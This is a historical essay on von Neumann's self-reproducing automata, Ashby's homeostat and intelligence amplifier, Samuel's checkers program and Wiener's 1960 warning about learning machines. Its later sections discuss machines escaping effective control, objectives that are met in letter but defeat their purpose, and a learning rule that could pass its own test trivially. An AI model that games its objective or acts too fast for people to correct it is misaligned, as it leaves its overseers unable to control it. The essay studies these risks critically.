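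The self-reproducing automaton supports only half of this claim. It shows that some automata can make their equals, or something slightly larger, but not that every simpler automaton must make something simpler than itself. B alone can copy a chain longer and more complicated than B. Von Neumann did not find this surprising, because somebody has to supply the original chain, but somebody also has to supply A with its description. He acknowledged that the threshold also depends on which parts are allowed. An automaton made from more versatile parts needs fewer of them, and he thought that starting with parts as capable as whole organisms would eliminate the problem by definition.

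He also lacked a definition of complexity. He used the word to mean something like "the potentiality to do things", so a machine is complex if it can do difficult things, however many parts it has. When he needed a measure, he counted parts, which he called the crudest possible standard. A machine can easily have more parts than another without being able to do more. If F is a hundred girders welded into a heap, for example, the offspring has more parts than its parent but can do nothing new. Von Neumann conceded that his claims would remain vague until somebody defined the concept properly, which he thought would require detailed study of examples like his own.

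He began such a study in 1952, replacing the floating parts with an endless grid of square cells. Each cell is in one of 29 states and communicates directly with its four neighbours. He promised rigorous proofs that an automaton in this grid could build any other and could reproduce itself. He also asked whether construction could progress from simpler automata to more complicated ones, but expected only a partial answer because the question needed a clearer formulation. He stopped work in 1953 with the design incomplete. Shannon (1958), in *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory*, still described the field as "by no means sharply defined". Burks found some major errors in the design, all correctable, and showed how to complete the self-reproducing automaton, but the threshold remained a conjecture.

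### Complexity, intelligence and control

*AI Risk & Opportunity* treats the 1949 passage as very close to I. J. Good's later idea of an intelligence explosion. A reader's comment below the timeline suggests that von Neumann may have been the first to discuss machines that create machines more intelligent than themselves. But his argument was about complexity rather than intelligence, and about building machines rather than designing them. If somebody gave A the description of a better chess player than any in existence, A could build it, much as a press can print a book that the printer could not have written. But A does not help to work out the description, which is the hard part. F might be a device that writes better descriptions, and each generation could then improve on the last, but the construction does not explain how to make such a device.

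The argument also does not show how quickly complexity would grow. "Explosive" in the 1949 text describes growth from one generation to the next, and von Neumann did not estimate how long a generation would take. An automaton that needs millions of parts to drift into it might take a very long time to reproduce, and most random changes to its description would be harmful.

The number of machines could grow much faster than their abilities. Burks notes that if B made three copies of the description instead of two, the process would begin with one complete automaton and end with two. After twenty generations there would be about a million, if the parts lasted and no machine failed. Such machines would have commercial uses. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, credits von Neumann with the idea that one could serve as a general-purpose factory.

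These automata have no aims, but people might still find them hard to control. Von Neumann came close to giving the reason in another part of the 1948 lecture. He said that engineers design computers to make every fault as conspicuous as possible, so that somebody can correct it immediately, whereas organisms are arranged to keep working with as little harm from faults as possible. Like an organism, an automaton with an altered F keeps working despite the fault. It also keeps reproducing, so there may be thousands of machines with the same fault by the time anyone notices it. Von Neumann did not draw this conclusion, and it applies only where machines can find energy and ready-made parts without human help, which he assumed they could do.

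He also doubted how well anyone can describe what a complicated machine does. In 1948 he gave the example of recognising triangles, including ones with curved sides, missing lines or only a shaded interior. Each case is easy to describe, but a complete account of visual resemblance might be longer than a diagram of the brain that recognises it. The logician Kurt Gödel discussed the idea in a letter that Burks printed with the Illinois lectures. Gödel was not convinced that a description of behaviour must use more symbols than a description of the machine. But he pointed out that no general procedure can predict what Turing's universal machine will do, so in one sense a complete description of its behaviour would be infinite. This supports Turing's reply to Lovelace better than self-reproduction does, because a designer who knows every part of a machine may still have no way to work out everything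 it will do.

### Ulam and the "singularity"

Von Neumann is often cited as the first person to speak of a technological singularity. The source is one sentence in *John von Neumann*, an obituary by his friend, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958), who had also suggested the grid of cells to him. Ulam recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology and changes in the way people live, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" after which human affairs as we know them could not continue.

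In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function approaches no limit, not even infinity. On the next page Ulam compared von Neumann's forecasts from history to "analytic continuation", which extends a function beyond the region where it is already known. Such an extension can break down at a singularity, so the remark may have meant only that nobody could predict the future from the past any longer.

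Ulam did not date the conversation or make clear which of them used the word, and he did not mention thinking machines or self-reproducing automata. The obituary does not indicate that he worked from a record made at the time. The letters between Oppenheimer and Ulam (1958) show that Ulam sent a draft to Robert Oppenheimer at the Institute for Advanced Study in December 1957, ten months after von Neumann's death, and explained that he had written it in haste to meet a deadline. The draft already contained the sentence about the singularity in its final wording. Oppenheimer replied that he would not change a word, but he was praising the article as a whole and did not comment on the conversation. Ulam's recollection is reasonable evidence that von Neumann took part in a discussion of where technology was heading, but it cannot show that he expected intelligent machines to cause the change.

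## Ashby: whether a machine can outplay its designer

Von Neumann's automaton could pass a random change on to its descendants, but he described no way to keep the good changes and discard the bad ones. Ross Ashby built a machine that did this on a small scale, and used it to argue that a machine could do better than its designer. Ashby was director of research at Barnwood House, a mental hospital in Gloucester. Haug (2016), in *The Thinking Machine*, calls him a central figure in British cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, largely because his books were popular.

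Ashby first described his machine, the homeostat, in December 1948 in the article "Design for a Brain". The Australian magazine Radio Science (1949) printed what seems to be the same text the following June. In it he wrote that a synthetic brain should not only play chess but "should eventually beat its own designer". Over the next eight years he worked out a general argument to support this, that a designer who supplies a test of success and plenty of possibilities to try can get a result he could not have specified himself. The argument is sound in principle, but the search may never end unless the machine can detect partial success.

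### Four magnets

Ashby began with feedback in a radar-controlled anti-aircraft gun, which receives signals from the target plane and its own shells and adjusts its aim to reduce the distance between them. If an engineer reversed one connection, the gun would increase the distance just as steadily. The gun's designer makes sure the connection is the right way round, but in a young animal many such connections are not yet set. A kitten may shrink from a saucer of milk and then run towards a fire. Ashby concluded that a mammal's brain has to set part of its own wiring, and he built the homeostat to show that a machine could do the same.

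The homeostat had four boxes, each with a pivoted magnet on top. A wire on each magnet dipped into a trough of water with a voltage across it, so the magnet's position determined how much current its box sent to the other three. These currents ran through coils around the other magnets and moved them, which changed the currents those boxes sent back. Depending on the strength and direction of the connections, the four magnets either settled in the centre or swung away from it.

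An operator could set the connections by hand or leave them to a stepping switch in each box. Each switch had 25 positions, and each position gave the connections different values, which Ashby had taken from a published table of random numbers. The four switches allowed 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations. When a magnet swung too far, the current from its box closed a relay, which moved that box's switch to a new position. The machine therefore kept changing its connections until it reached a combination that held the magnets near the centre.

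Ashby chose the rule and the table of numbers but not the final wiring, and he did not need to know which combinations were stable. His colleagues tried to confuse the machine. They reversed a connection, turned a magnet round, put bars across the troughs so that the magnets could swing only one way, and tied two magnets together with a glass fibre. Each time, the machine settled on a new combination that worked under the new conditions. Ashby said it would adapt to any such change, whether or not he had originally intended that kind of change.

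Time's *The Thinking Machine* reported Ashby's claim that the homeostat really thinks, because it acts on its own when its situation changes, and remarked that a seesaw, a compass needle or a sunflower does that too. The comparison is a little unfair, because a compass needle always returns to north, whereas the homeostat reset its own connections at random when the old ones stopped working. But it had almost no memory, so it lost its adaptation to one situation when it adapted to the next. Ashby compared it to a child who could learn two times three only by forgetting two times two. He thought that more boxes and some minor alterations would fix this. Complexity Digest's *Principles of the self-organizing system* (2022), introducing one of his later papers, notes that he attributed everything new in the homeostat's behaviour to the random resetting rather than to an inborn tendency to change.

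### The slave-brain and its rival

In the 1948 article, Ashby compared two ways of making a chess machine. In the first, which he called a "slave-brain", the designer gives a computer his own criteria for judging positions. Every part of the machine has an exact duty, its thousandth game is no better than its first, and Ashby thought its strategy could only be as good as its designer's. The second machine works like a homeostat. It receives no advice, only a signal when it makes an illegal move or when a game ends in mate. It starts by moving more or less at random and plays very badly, but it gradually drops the lines of play that lose and develops the ones that win. These improvements do not depend on details the designer supplied, so Ashby thought the machine could eventually play with more subtlety and depth than its designer.

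Ashby underrated the slave-brain, a computer that uses its designer's criteria. It can apply them to thousands of positions that he has no time to consider, and may beat him without learning anything. But it will repeat any mistake in the criteria, which a machine that learns might correct.

Ashby returned to the question in 1952 in "Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay Its Designer?", a paper for a philosophical journal. Roger Conant summarises the argument in *Mechanisms of Intelligence* (1981), his edited collection of Ashby's papers. The traditional Argument from Design for the existence of God takes it as obvious that a machine cannot contain more design than its designer put in. Ashby replied that it can, if the designer builds it to use information from its own experience. The machine's design then comes from both its designer and the environment that has supplied it with information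 since it was built.

Suppose that a designer gives a chess machine the rules, a way to recognise checkmate and a device that picks moves at random, and that the machine keeps a record of the moves that led to wins. After 10,000 games the record may include a trap that the designer has never seen. He told the machine to keep whatever wins, but he cannot have put the trap there himself. It is in the record because the random device happened to produce it and opponents fell for it. (Turing gave his learning machine a tape of random figures for much the same reason.)

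Ashby's *Design for a Brain* (1952) extends the idea from chess to all learned behaviour. Ashby described learning as a kind of natural selection. Unstable arrangements tend to destroy themselves and be replaced by stable ones, much as successful animals replace unsuccessful ones because dead animals cannot breed. He maintained that any system capable of adaptation must be "assembled largely at random". He thought people could use this principle to make a machine's behaviour "as adaptive as we please". Norbert Wiener titled his 1953 review of the book "A Machine Wiser Than Its Maker".

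However, a system can be stable without succeeding at anything, like a stopped clock. Ashby acknowledged that stability would mean little in an inert system, and relied on the brain being so active that it could remain stable only by behaving in complex ways. In the homeostat, a steady magnet in the centre counted as success only because Ashby had decided it should.

### The stoker and the secretary

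*Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* (Ashby, 1956) applied the argument to problems that no human being could solve. Ashby mainly had economic and social problems in mind, because he thought people had "built a civilization beyond our understanding". He saw no use in waiting for a genius to solve them, since intelligence tests found few people with an IQ above 150 and nobody above 200. He compared this to Roman engineering. The Romans might have tried to breed stronger slaves, but the real advance came when people learned to use steam power. A modern workman can use about ten thousand times the power of his own muscles, and an "intelligence-amplifier" with the same ratio would give him an IQ of a million.

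Ashby argued that answers are easy to produce but hard to select. Any random sequence contains every answer if it is long enough. His example was a trigonometric equation of 13 symbols, each drawn from 50 possible signs. There are 50¹³ such strings, or about 2⁷³, so 73 binary digits are enough to encode the equation. If a left turn by an air molecule stands for 0 and a right turn for 1, the molecules in a cubic centimetre of air produce the equation more than a hundred thousand times a second, along with all the false versions. A child who doodles the equation is not a mathematician, because he will just as readily doodle a wrong one. Ashby thought a genius was remarkable for the ability to reject bad ideas.

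Ashby then took up the objection that a machine can select only what its designer has made it select. A medieval engineer who knew only levers and pulleys might likewise have said that no machine can give out more work than a man puts in. Yet one stoker can keep a whole factory running, because his muscles only lift the coal into the furnace, and the burning coal turns the wheels. The extra work comes from energy already in the coal, so neither stage creates energy.

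Selection can also take place in two stages. Ashby measured selection in bits, where one bit is a choice between two equal possibilities. A man who knows two plumbers, Brown and Green, and decides to telephone Green has made a selection of one bit. This leads his secretary to make a much larger selection, of 15.6 bits, when she finds Green's number among the 50,000 in the directory (2¹⁵·⁶ is about 50,000). In the same way, a designer can specify a few conditions that an economy should satisfy and leave a machine to find one that satisfies them among all the possible arrangements.

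The analogy leaves out the work that the larger selection requires. Coal supplies the stoker's extra power, but the secretary can select more only because somebody has already put the directory in alphabetical order. Without the directory, she would have to ring one number after another until Green answered, about 25,000 calls on average. A machine that selects by blind trial also has no ordered list to consult, and each further bit of selection doubles the number of trials it needs.

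Ashby expressed the method as a theorem. At each step the machine tests the state of the system it is trying to improve. If the state fails, the machine changes its settings, using a random source so that it never runs out of new ones. If the state passes, it leaves the settings alone. If the system and the machine both come to rest, and stay at rest whatever the random source produces, the settings are no longer changing, so the state must have passed the test. The whole can therefore come to rest only at a solution. The theorem is correct, but it assumes that the process comes to rest and doesn't show how long that will take. A machine that picks settings at random will need a hundred trials on average if one setting in a hundred passes, and a billion billion if only one in a billion billion does.

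### A thousand switches

Ashby knew that time was the main difficulty and devoted the second half of the paper to it. His first example was a chess position with ten men on each side, each able to move to about six squares. He calculated that a machine examining a million possibilities a second would take nearly a billion billion years to consider two moves by each player. He called this estimate crude and stressed that it was only an upper bound, but it is wrong because he multiplied as if all ten men moved at every turn. A player moves only one man, so there are about 60 choices each turn and 60⁴, or about 13 million, possibilities over four moves, which the machine would examine in about 13 seconds.

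The difficulty is still real. Suppose a machine has 1,000 switches, each either up or down, and only one combination works. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰¹. If the machine can detect only whether the whole combination works, it will have to try half of them on average, even if it never repeats one. At a trillion trials a second, this would take more than 10²⁸¹ years. A machine a million times faster would still take more than 10²⁷⁵ years.

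Now suppose that each switch has a light that comes on when the switch is in the right position. The machine can solve the problem in two trials by setting every switch to "down", seeing which lights are off, and moving those switches up. If it can look at only one light at a time, it needs at most a thousand trials. Ashby gave a similar example with 1,000 components and 100 possible values for each. There are 100¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations to search, but selecting each component's value separately takes at most 100,000 trials, or a little over a day at one trial a second.

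Most problems fall somewhere in between. Suppose there is one light for every ten switches, and it comes on only when all ten are right. Each group has 1,024 settings, so the machine needs at most 102,400 trials to work through the hundred groups in turn. With one light for every hundred switches, it may need about 10³¹ trials, which would take some 400 billion years at a trillion trials a second. Blind trial is therefore practical only if no large group of choices must all be right before any progress shows.

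Ashby gave several reasons to think that real problems are easier than the worst case. People can search in a model instead of in the world, as Leverrier and Adams did when they found Neptune with pencil and paper in a few months. Small changes often have small effects, so a machine need not test every value. Past experience rules out many possibilities. He thought the most important reason was that many systems consist of parts that are independent, at least for a time, so a machine can get each part right separately. In *Design for a Brain* he had already used three chapters to show that his principle is inadequate unless some of a system's variables stay constant part of the time.

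Ashby had little evidence that societies have such parts. He wrote that there was "reason to believe" it but admitted that nobody had adequately explored the question. One of his own examples suggests they don't. He imagined a machine deciding on the best ratio of coal to oil, how much to invest in heavy industry, and how much more to pay skilled workers than unskilled ones. Heavy industry uses coal and employs skilled workers, so a good answer to one of these questions may become a bad one when the answers to the others change. Ashby claimed only that the possibility of his method working was "still open".

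He also conceded in 1956 that chess is a poor test of a mechanical brain, because moving one piece by one square can completely change the value of a position. This counts against his confidence in 1948. A machine that receives feedback only on illegal moves and checkmates may play forty legal moves and lose, with no indication of which move was the mistake. Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which did learn to beat its programmer, also scored positions mid-game.

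### Where the lights come from

Somebody has to connect the lights to the switches. If the designer does it himself, he must already know the right position of every switch, and the machine will find only what he could have told it. Ashby's argument therefore requires signs of progress that someone can recognise without knowing the answer. Such signs do exist. For example, a person tuning a radio can hear the programme becoming clearer without knowing the station's frequency. The homeostat had similar signs, because each box's relay responded to its own magnet, but they were unreliable, since a change in one box could upset another that had been steady. The machine could manage without reliable signs because it had fewer than 400,000 combinations to try.

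Where such signs exist, Ashby's argument succeeds against Lovelace's objection as most people understood it. The machine can produce a result that its designer did not foresee, and acquire a structure that nobody designed. But the argument does not show that the machine will have an aim its designer did not give it, since he still decides what counts as success. Ashby's conditions for the amplifier were fewer than 100,000 people unemployed, fewer than ten crimes of violence a week, and an income of more than £500 a year for every family. An arrangement that conscripted the unemployed into the army on £501 a year and put everyone else under curfew would meet these conditions. Ashby presumably did not want that, but none of his conditions excluded it. A machine that can search more possibilities is more likely to find one that meets the stated conditions but defeats their purpose.

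In the basic scheme, the machine would also carry out its trials on the real economy, and would keep disturbing it until the figures were right. If it searched in a model instead, people could examine each proposal before adopting it, provided they understood it. But the future machine Ashby described in 1948, in the text printed by Radio Science, would use principles that were still obscure. It might take in vast tables of statistics and scientific facts, then produce long, intricate instructions, "rather meaningless to those who had to obey them", that gradually resolved the world's political and economic difficulties. The Polish writer Stanisław Lem later discussed the amplifier in his own account of handing decisions to machines.

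Time's *Intelligence Amplifier* compared Ashby's machine to the engine of a bulldozer, which amplifies the driver's muscle power. But a driver can see where the bulldozer is going and stop it before it hits a house. People who obeyed the machine's instructions without understanding them could judge them only by their results, and the results of a twenty-year plan for heavy industry might come too late to undo.

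## Samuel's checkers program: a machine that beat its programmer

Ashby had argued in general terms that a machine could outplay its designer. By the end of the 1950s, Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had produced a working example, a checkers program he wrote in his spare time. His first version, which ran in 1952, could not learn. He finished one that could in 1955 and demonstrated it on television on 24 February 1956. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, which reprints an account by the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer, says that IBM's president expected that showing the program to shareholders would raise the share price by fifteen points, and that it did.

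Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) claims in its abstract that a computer can learn, in only 8 or 10 hours of playing time, to play better checkers than the person who wrote its program.

### Looking ahead

A computer could in principle play perfect checkers by following every line of play to the end. Samuel put the number of choices at about 10⁴⁰, and calculated that a machine considering three of them every billionth of a second would need 10²¹ centuries. His program instead looked only a few moves ahead and estimated how good the resulting positions were.

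The program listed its own legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, its answers to those replies, and so on. It scored the positions at the end of each line and worked backwards, taking the highest score when it was its own turn and the lowest when it was the opponent's. If a move allowed two replies, one leading to a score of +7 and the other to −20, the move was worth −20, because a sensible opponent would choose the second. The program normally looked at least three moves ahead, counting each player's moves separately. It looked further if a capture was pending, up to a limit of twenty moves, and usually took no more than about 30 seconds per turn.

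The score was a weighted sum:

score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + …

Each f is a feature of the position, a number that compares the two sides in some respect. One feature compares how many squares each side can move to, and another compares how many pieces each side has in the centre of the board. Each w is a weight that determines how much the feature matters and whether it counts for or against the player. Samuel fixed the part of the score for the most important feature, the advantage in pieces, and valued a king at one and a half ordinary men. The program could learn the rest of the score.

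### Memory and generalisation

Samuel tried two ways of getting the program to learn. In one, which he called rote learning, the program stored the positions it met in play, along with the scores it had calculated for them by looking ahead. Suppose it always looked three moves ahead. If a position at the end of its search was already in memory, the stored score took account of three further moves, so the program was in effect looking six ahead. It then stored the improved score, which later games could build on.

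With about 53,000 positions in memory, the program played very good openings and recognised most won and lost endings well in advance. Its middle game had hardly improved, and Samuel thought it would need at least twenty times as many positions to get much better there. He rated it "a rather better-than-average novice". At first, when the program had two kings against one, nearly every move led to a position it had stored as a win, so its scores did not favour moves that brought the win closer. Samuel fixed this by slightly reducing a position's score for each move needed to reach it.

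In the other method, which Samuel called generalisation, the program changed its scoring formula instead of keeping positions from earlier games. He gave the program a list of 38 features besides the piece advantage. It used 16 at a time and held the other 22 in reserve. After each move it noted which active feature had been the least useful guide. A feature that came last eight times went to the bottom of the reserve list, and the one at the top replaced it.

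For practice, the program played against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its formula after every move, while Beta kept the same one throughout a game. If Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's formula. Samuel treated three losses by Alpha as a sign that it was on the wrong track, and the program then set the largest weight in Alpha's formula to zero to force a change.

### How an adjustment reverses a choice

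Alpha had no teacher to tell it whether a move was good, so it compared its own estimates. It scored a position, and a turn later it looked ahead from the new position to get a second score. If the second score was lower, Alpha gave less weight to the features that had raised the first score and more to those that had lowered it.

In a simplified example, the formula has two features, advancement (how far a side's men have moved up the board) and mobility (how many squares the side can move to), and the program must choose between moves X and Y. The figures are invented, but the arithmetic follows Samuel's rule.

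| | Advancement | Mobility | Score with weights 4 and 2 | Score with weights 2 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move X | +2 | −1 | 8 − 2 = 6 | 4 − 4 = 0 |
| Move Y | 0 | +2 | 0 + 4 = 4 | 0 + 8 = 8 |

Advancement starts with a weight of 4 and mobility with a weight of 2, so Alpha plays X. On its next turn it looks ahead and finds that the best score it can expect is −2, which is 8 lower than its earlier estimate. Advancement had wrongly raised that estimate, while mobility had correctly lowered it.

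The program kept a running average for each feature, adding +1 when the feature pointed the right way and −1 when it did not. Early on, each new result counted for one sixteenth of the average. If advancement stood at 0.40 and mobility at 0.38, they move to about 0.31 and 0.42. The feature with the highest average got the largest weight, and the others got smaller weights in steps of a factor of two. Mobility's weight therefore rises to 4 and advancement's drops to 2, so Alpha will play Y the next time it has the same choice.

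One result can reverse the order here only because the two averages are so close. Reversing the order usually took many moves, and by then Alpha might have encountered a hundred positions that Samuel never saw.

Samuel noticed that a program using this method could meet its test perfectly without learning anything about checkers. A formula that merely counted the squares on the board would give the same score every time, so its estimates would always agree and the program would never find anything to correct. The fixed piece advantage prevented this, because that part of the score changes whenever a player loses a piece.

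### Ten hours of practice

For a first series of 28 games, Samuel gave Alpha 16 arbitrarily chosen features, all weighted equally. Alpha played extremely poorly in the first seven games and won three. It then won six of the next seven, five of the seven after that, and two of the last seven. Because Beta kept taking over Alpha's improvements, these scores are a poorer guide to its progress than the opinions of people who played it. Some fairly good amateurs who played the program between the fifteenth and twenty-first games found it "tricky but beatable", and by the end it seemed to be approaching the level of "a better-than-average player".

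The learning was erratic, however. At least twenty different features held the largest weight at some point, and two of them returned to the top with their signs reversed. Samuel found that bad play by an opponent often misled the program, and that new features rose to the top on too little evidence. He changed the rules to deal with both problems and ran a second series, in which Alpha won 18 of the first 28 games, lost four and drew six. The first 13 or 14 games showed that many of the weights had started with the wrong sign, so the program had been counting advantages as disadvantages or the reverse. After 42 games, the largest weight belonged to a feature that combined mobility with control of the centre.

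At 30 seconds a move, about 18 games of the length Samuel recorded would fit in ten hours. This estimate matches his account of the first series fairly well, but it excludes the time he spent between the two series finding out what had gone wrong.

The claim that the program outplayed its author rests on less evidence than its fame suggests. The 1959 paper reports no games between them. American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence* puts the program's first wins over Samuel "quite early on", and by 1964 he regularly lost to it. But he was easy to beat, and in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967) he called himself "not a very good checker player".

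The program's improvement within each series is better evidence of learning than a win over Samuel would be, because the machine and the method of search stayed the same while the formula changed. Like Ashby's slave-brain, the program might have beaten him by search alone, and Samuel thought it played "a fairly interesting game" even without learning. But the improvement was uneven. After 28 games the program had a good middle game, but its openings were weak and it still could not win with two kings against one in a double corner.

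### The game against Nealey

In 1961 the editors of the anthology *Computers and Thought* asked Samuel for an appendix on the best game his program had played. He responded by challenging a stronger opponent, and in 1962 the program beat Robert Nealey, a blind player from Stamford, Connecticut. IBM's *Research News* described Nealey as a former state champion and "one of the nation's foremost players". The Centre for Computing History's *Arthur Lee Samuel* calls him the reigning state champion, ranked fourth in the country.

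Schaeffer found that Nealey did not win the Connecticut title until 1966 and had not played in any leading tournaments. IBM's *The games that helped AI evolve* now calls him a "self-described" master. Schaeffer also checked the game with his own, much stronger program, Chinook. The game was heading for a draw until Nealey's sixteenth move, when he took the last guard off his back row and let the program have a king, getting nothing in return. Nine moves later the program blundered with a move that Samuel annotated as a masterstroke. Nealey could then have drawn, but he missed the chance. He wrote that the machine had played "a perfect ending without one misstep".

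Nealey won the rematch, played by mail, with one win and five draws. According to Samuel, the world champion Walter Hellman won all four of his mail games against the program in 1965, but drew a hurried game in person. According to Schaeffer, the program lost four games to Hellman and four to his challenger, Derek Oldbury, at the 1966 world championship match. The two accounts may describe separate occasions, but in both Hellman clearly outplayed the program.

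By then many people believed that computers had mastered checkers. In 1965 the mathematician Richard Bellman thought it safe to predict that the game would be "completely decidable" within ten years, and in 1979 the magazine *Omni* claimed that computers had been unbeatable at it for some time. When Schaeffer asked in 1992 why a Canadian funding agency had rejected his checkers project, a member replied, "Didn't Samuel solve that game thirty years ago?" Computers did eventually master the game. Schaeffer, Lake and colleagues (1996), in *CHINOOK*, describe their program as the World Man-Machine Champion, and in 2007 Schaeffer's team proved that checkers is a draw if neither side makes a mistake.

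The comparison with Samuel still holds, because he was a weak player and a program could beat him while playing far below championship standard. But the Nealey game is poor evidence that a learning machine had overtaken human experts.

### What Samuel decided

Wiener (1960) warned in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that learning machines might baffle their programmers. Samuel published a refutation the same year, so it matters what he had decided in advance in his checkers program and what he had left to the machine.

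Samuel set the program's aim himself. He wrote that the sign of the piece advantage must be "fixed by the experimenter" because it is one of the instructions that define the task. If he had reversed it, the program would have played give-away checkers, in which the object is to lose your pieces. Practice would have made it better at that game, and the learning procedure could not have turned it back to ordinary checkers.

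Samuel also supplied the list of features. The program could learn that mobility mattered more than advancement, but it could not add new features to the list. Samuel wanted it to generate its own but never found a satisfactory way to do this. In 1967 he wrote that the goal was as far off as it had been in 1959. He had come across some of the features on his list more or less by accident, and he had left out some of the experts' ideas because he could not work out how to define them, so the list was not simply a summary of what he knew about the game.

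Samuel also chose the learning rule, the limits on the search, and the conditions for replacing a feature. He did not choose the final weights, which came from applying his rule to the games the program had played. In the second series, many of the weights had the opposite sign from the one they started with. He did not choose the moves either, since they depended on the weights and on the opponent's play.

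Samuel could have worked out any of the moves with pencil and paper, given the weights and enough time. The computer took 7.5 milliseconds to score a position with 16 features, so it could score at most 4,000 positions in 30 seconds. At a minute per position, checking a single move by hand could have taken him more than 66 hours. He had no need to hurry, because a bad move could only lose a game of checkers, and if the learning went wrong he could stop the program and return it to an earlier state.

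## Wiener's warning of 1960 and Samuel's refutation

Wiener thought that people would soon give learning machines tasks where a mistake would do more harm than losing a game and there would be less time to correct it. His main evidence was Samuel's checkers program. He made this argument in a lecture to the American Association for the Advancement of Science in Chicago on 27 December 1959, and *Science* published the lecture the following May as "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation".

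Wiener started by rejecting the slogan that nothing can come out of a machine that has not been put into it. He also rejected the conclusion people often drew from it, that a machine must always remain subject to its makers, who can interfere with it or change its policy whenever they like. The slogan is about where a machine's results come from, which is a separate matter from whether anyone can stop the machine in time. Wiener's argument against the conclusion is stronger than his argument against the slogan, and it would hold even if the slogan were true.

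### The argument

Wiener did not set out his argument formally, but it runs roughly as follows:

1. A machine that learns can find tactics, and even a strategy, that its designer did not foresee.
2. The designer may be able to work out what the machine is doing, but perhaps only after it has finished.
3. People control a machine by observing what it does and correcting it. If they understand it too late, they will not know when to switch it off, even if the switch works.
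4. A machine works towards the aim that people have put into it, which may differ from what they want.
5. If the machine also acts too fast or too irrevocably for correction, this difference can cause a disaster before anyone intervenes.

In the first step of his argument, Wiener compared two kinds of game-playing machine. One scores its moves with fixed weights, so an opponent who finds a trick that beats it can keep using it. The other reviews its past games and changes the weights, as Samuel's program did, so the trick may stop working. Wiener concluded that checkers programs of this kind "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of their makers. That is true only if completely effective control means knowing every move in advance. Samuel could stop his program whenever he liked, so the first step shows only that a program can surprise its maker.

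In the second step of his argument, Wiener granted that people may be able to understand any machine they build "sooner or later", but thought this might take them years or even generations. The checkers program needed about 30 seconds to choose a move that could have taken Samuel more than 66 hours to check by hand. The delay did no harm in checkers, but a driver who reacts too slowly may hit a wall. Wiener stressed that a machine could cause such harm just by being faster than people, without being more intelligent.

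### Knowing when to switch off

Wiener explained the third step by comparing two medical conditions. A paralysed patient cannot move his muscles. A patient with locomotor ataxia may have sound muscles and motor nerves, but he cannot stand up because he receives no information about his body's position. The owner of a machine may likewise have a working switch but not know when to use it. When Turing suggested turning off the power "at strategic moments", he assumed that people would recognise those moments.

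Wiener's first illustration doesn't fit his argument. In the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy enchants a broom to carry water, cannot remember the spell that stops it, and is close to drowning when his master returns. But the boy can see the water rising and knows the broom should stop, so in Wiener's own terms he is paralysed rather than ataxic.

The bottle factory is a better example. Its owner programs it for maximum production and goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped it. Suppose the factory makes 100,000 bottles a day and he can sell 60,000. After 180 days he has 7.2 million unsold bottles. If he had counted his stock every 30 days, he would have noticed the problem at 1.2 million. But if the surplus grew ten times as fast, it would reach 7.2 million in 18 days, before his first count. The damage is the machine's speed multiplied by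 the owner's delay, so a faster machine needs more frequent checks, and at some speed people can no longer make them often enough.

### Asking for the wrong thing

The factory owner also gave the wrong order, because he wanted profit but asked for bottles. Wiener's main illustration of this fourth step was "The Monkey's Paw", a horror story by W. W. Jacobs. A father uses a talisman to wish for £200. An official from the factory where his son works then tells him that the son has died in the machinery and that the company is offering £200 in consolation. The father wishes his son back, hears a ghost knock at the door, and uses his last wish to send it away.

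Unlike the factory owner, the father got exactly the amount he wanted, but harm came to something he had not thought to mention. Wiener warned that anybody who starts a machine too fast to correct should be sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

In the story of the monkey's paw, the wishes were meant to go wrong, so it is a misleading comparison for machines in that respect. When Wiener retold it in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), he included the detail that a holy man had enchanted the paw to prove the folly of defying fate. Nothing about taking orders literally makes a machine more likely to obtain money through a fatal accident than by selling furniture. A literal machine causes harm only where a harmful method scores best or turns up first, and Wiener did not show how often this would happen.

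In his war-game example, however, the harmful method may well score best. Wiener thought it quite likely that learning machines would help to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Enough real wars to teach them would probably wipe out humanity, so they would have to learn from a game, as officers do. The game would need rules for deciding who had won. These might give a side one point for each enemy missile base it destroys and take away one for each base it loses. A plan that destroys 90 bases and loses 40 would then win by 50 points, even if nobody in either country survived.

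People using the war game also lack two advantages that the factory owner had. He could stop the machine and sell what was left, whereas nobody can call back a missile. He could also compare his order with long experience of the bottle trade, but there were no experts in atomic war. Wiener later added that people who expected the least destruction could pose as patriots, which gave the game's designers a motive to leave the destruction out of the score.

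### The clever slave and the obedient one

Wiener's slave example concerns intelligence, not speed or badly worded orders. He observed that an owner wants his slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He supposed that many clever Greek slaves had dominated less intelligent Roman masters. He thought that as machines became more capable, the rule of machines that Butler had foreseen would come closer.

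The Greek slave is the weakest of Wiener's examples. A slave had wishes of his own before anyone bought him, and nothing else in Wiener's argument gives a machine any. The comparison still works without such wishes if the master comes to rely on advice he cannot judge and lets the slave decide for him. But then it depends on people deferring to machines they do not understand, a premise Turing also needed and did not defend.

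By 1964 Wiener was worried about the opposite kind of slave, one that never objects. He described the "gadget worshiper", a manager who likes machines because they are efficient and never talk back. A human subordinate may refuse a monstrous order, or at least look shocked, but a machine won't do either. Wiener suspected that such managers also wanted to avoid responsibility, and compared this to giving some members of a firing squad blank cartridges. This version of his worry is more convincing because it doesn't require the machine to have a will. An organisation that replaces its staff with machines does lose the people who might have objected.

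### How Wiener's view changed

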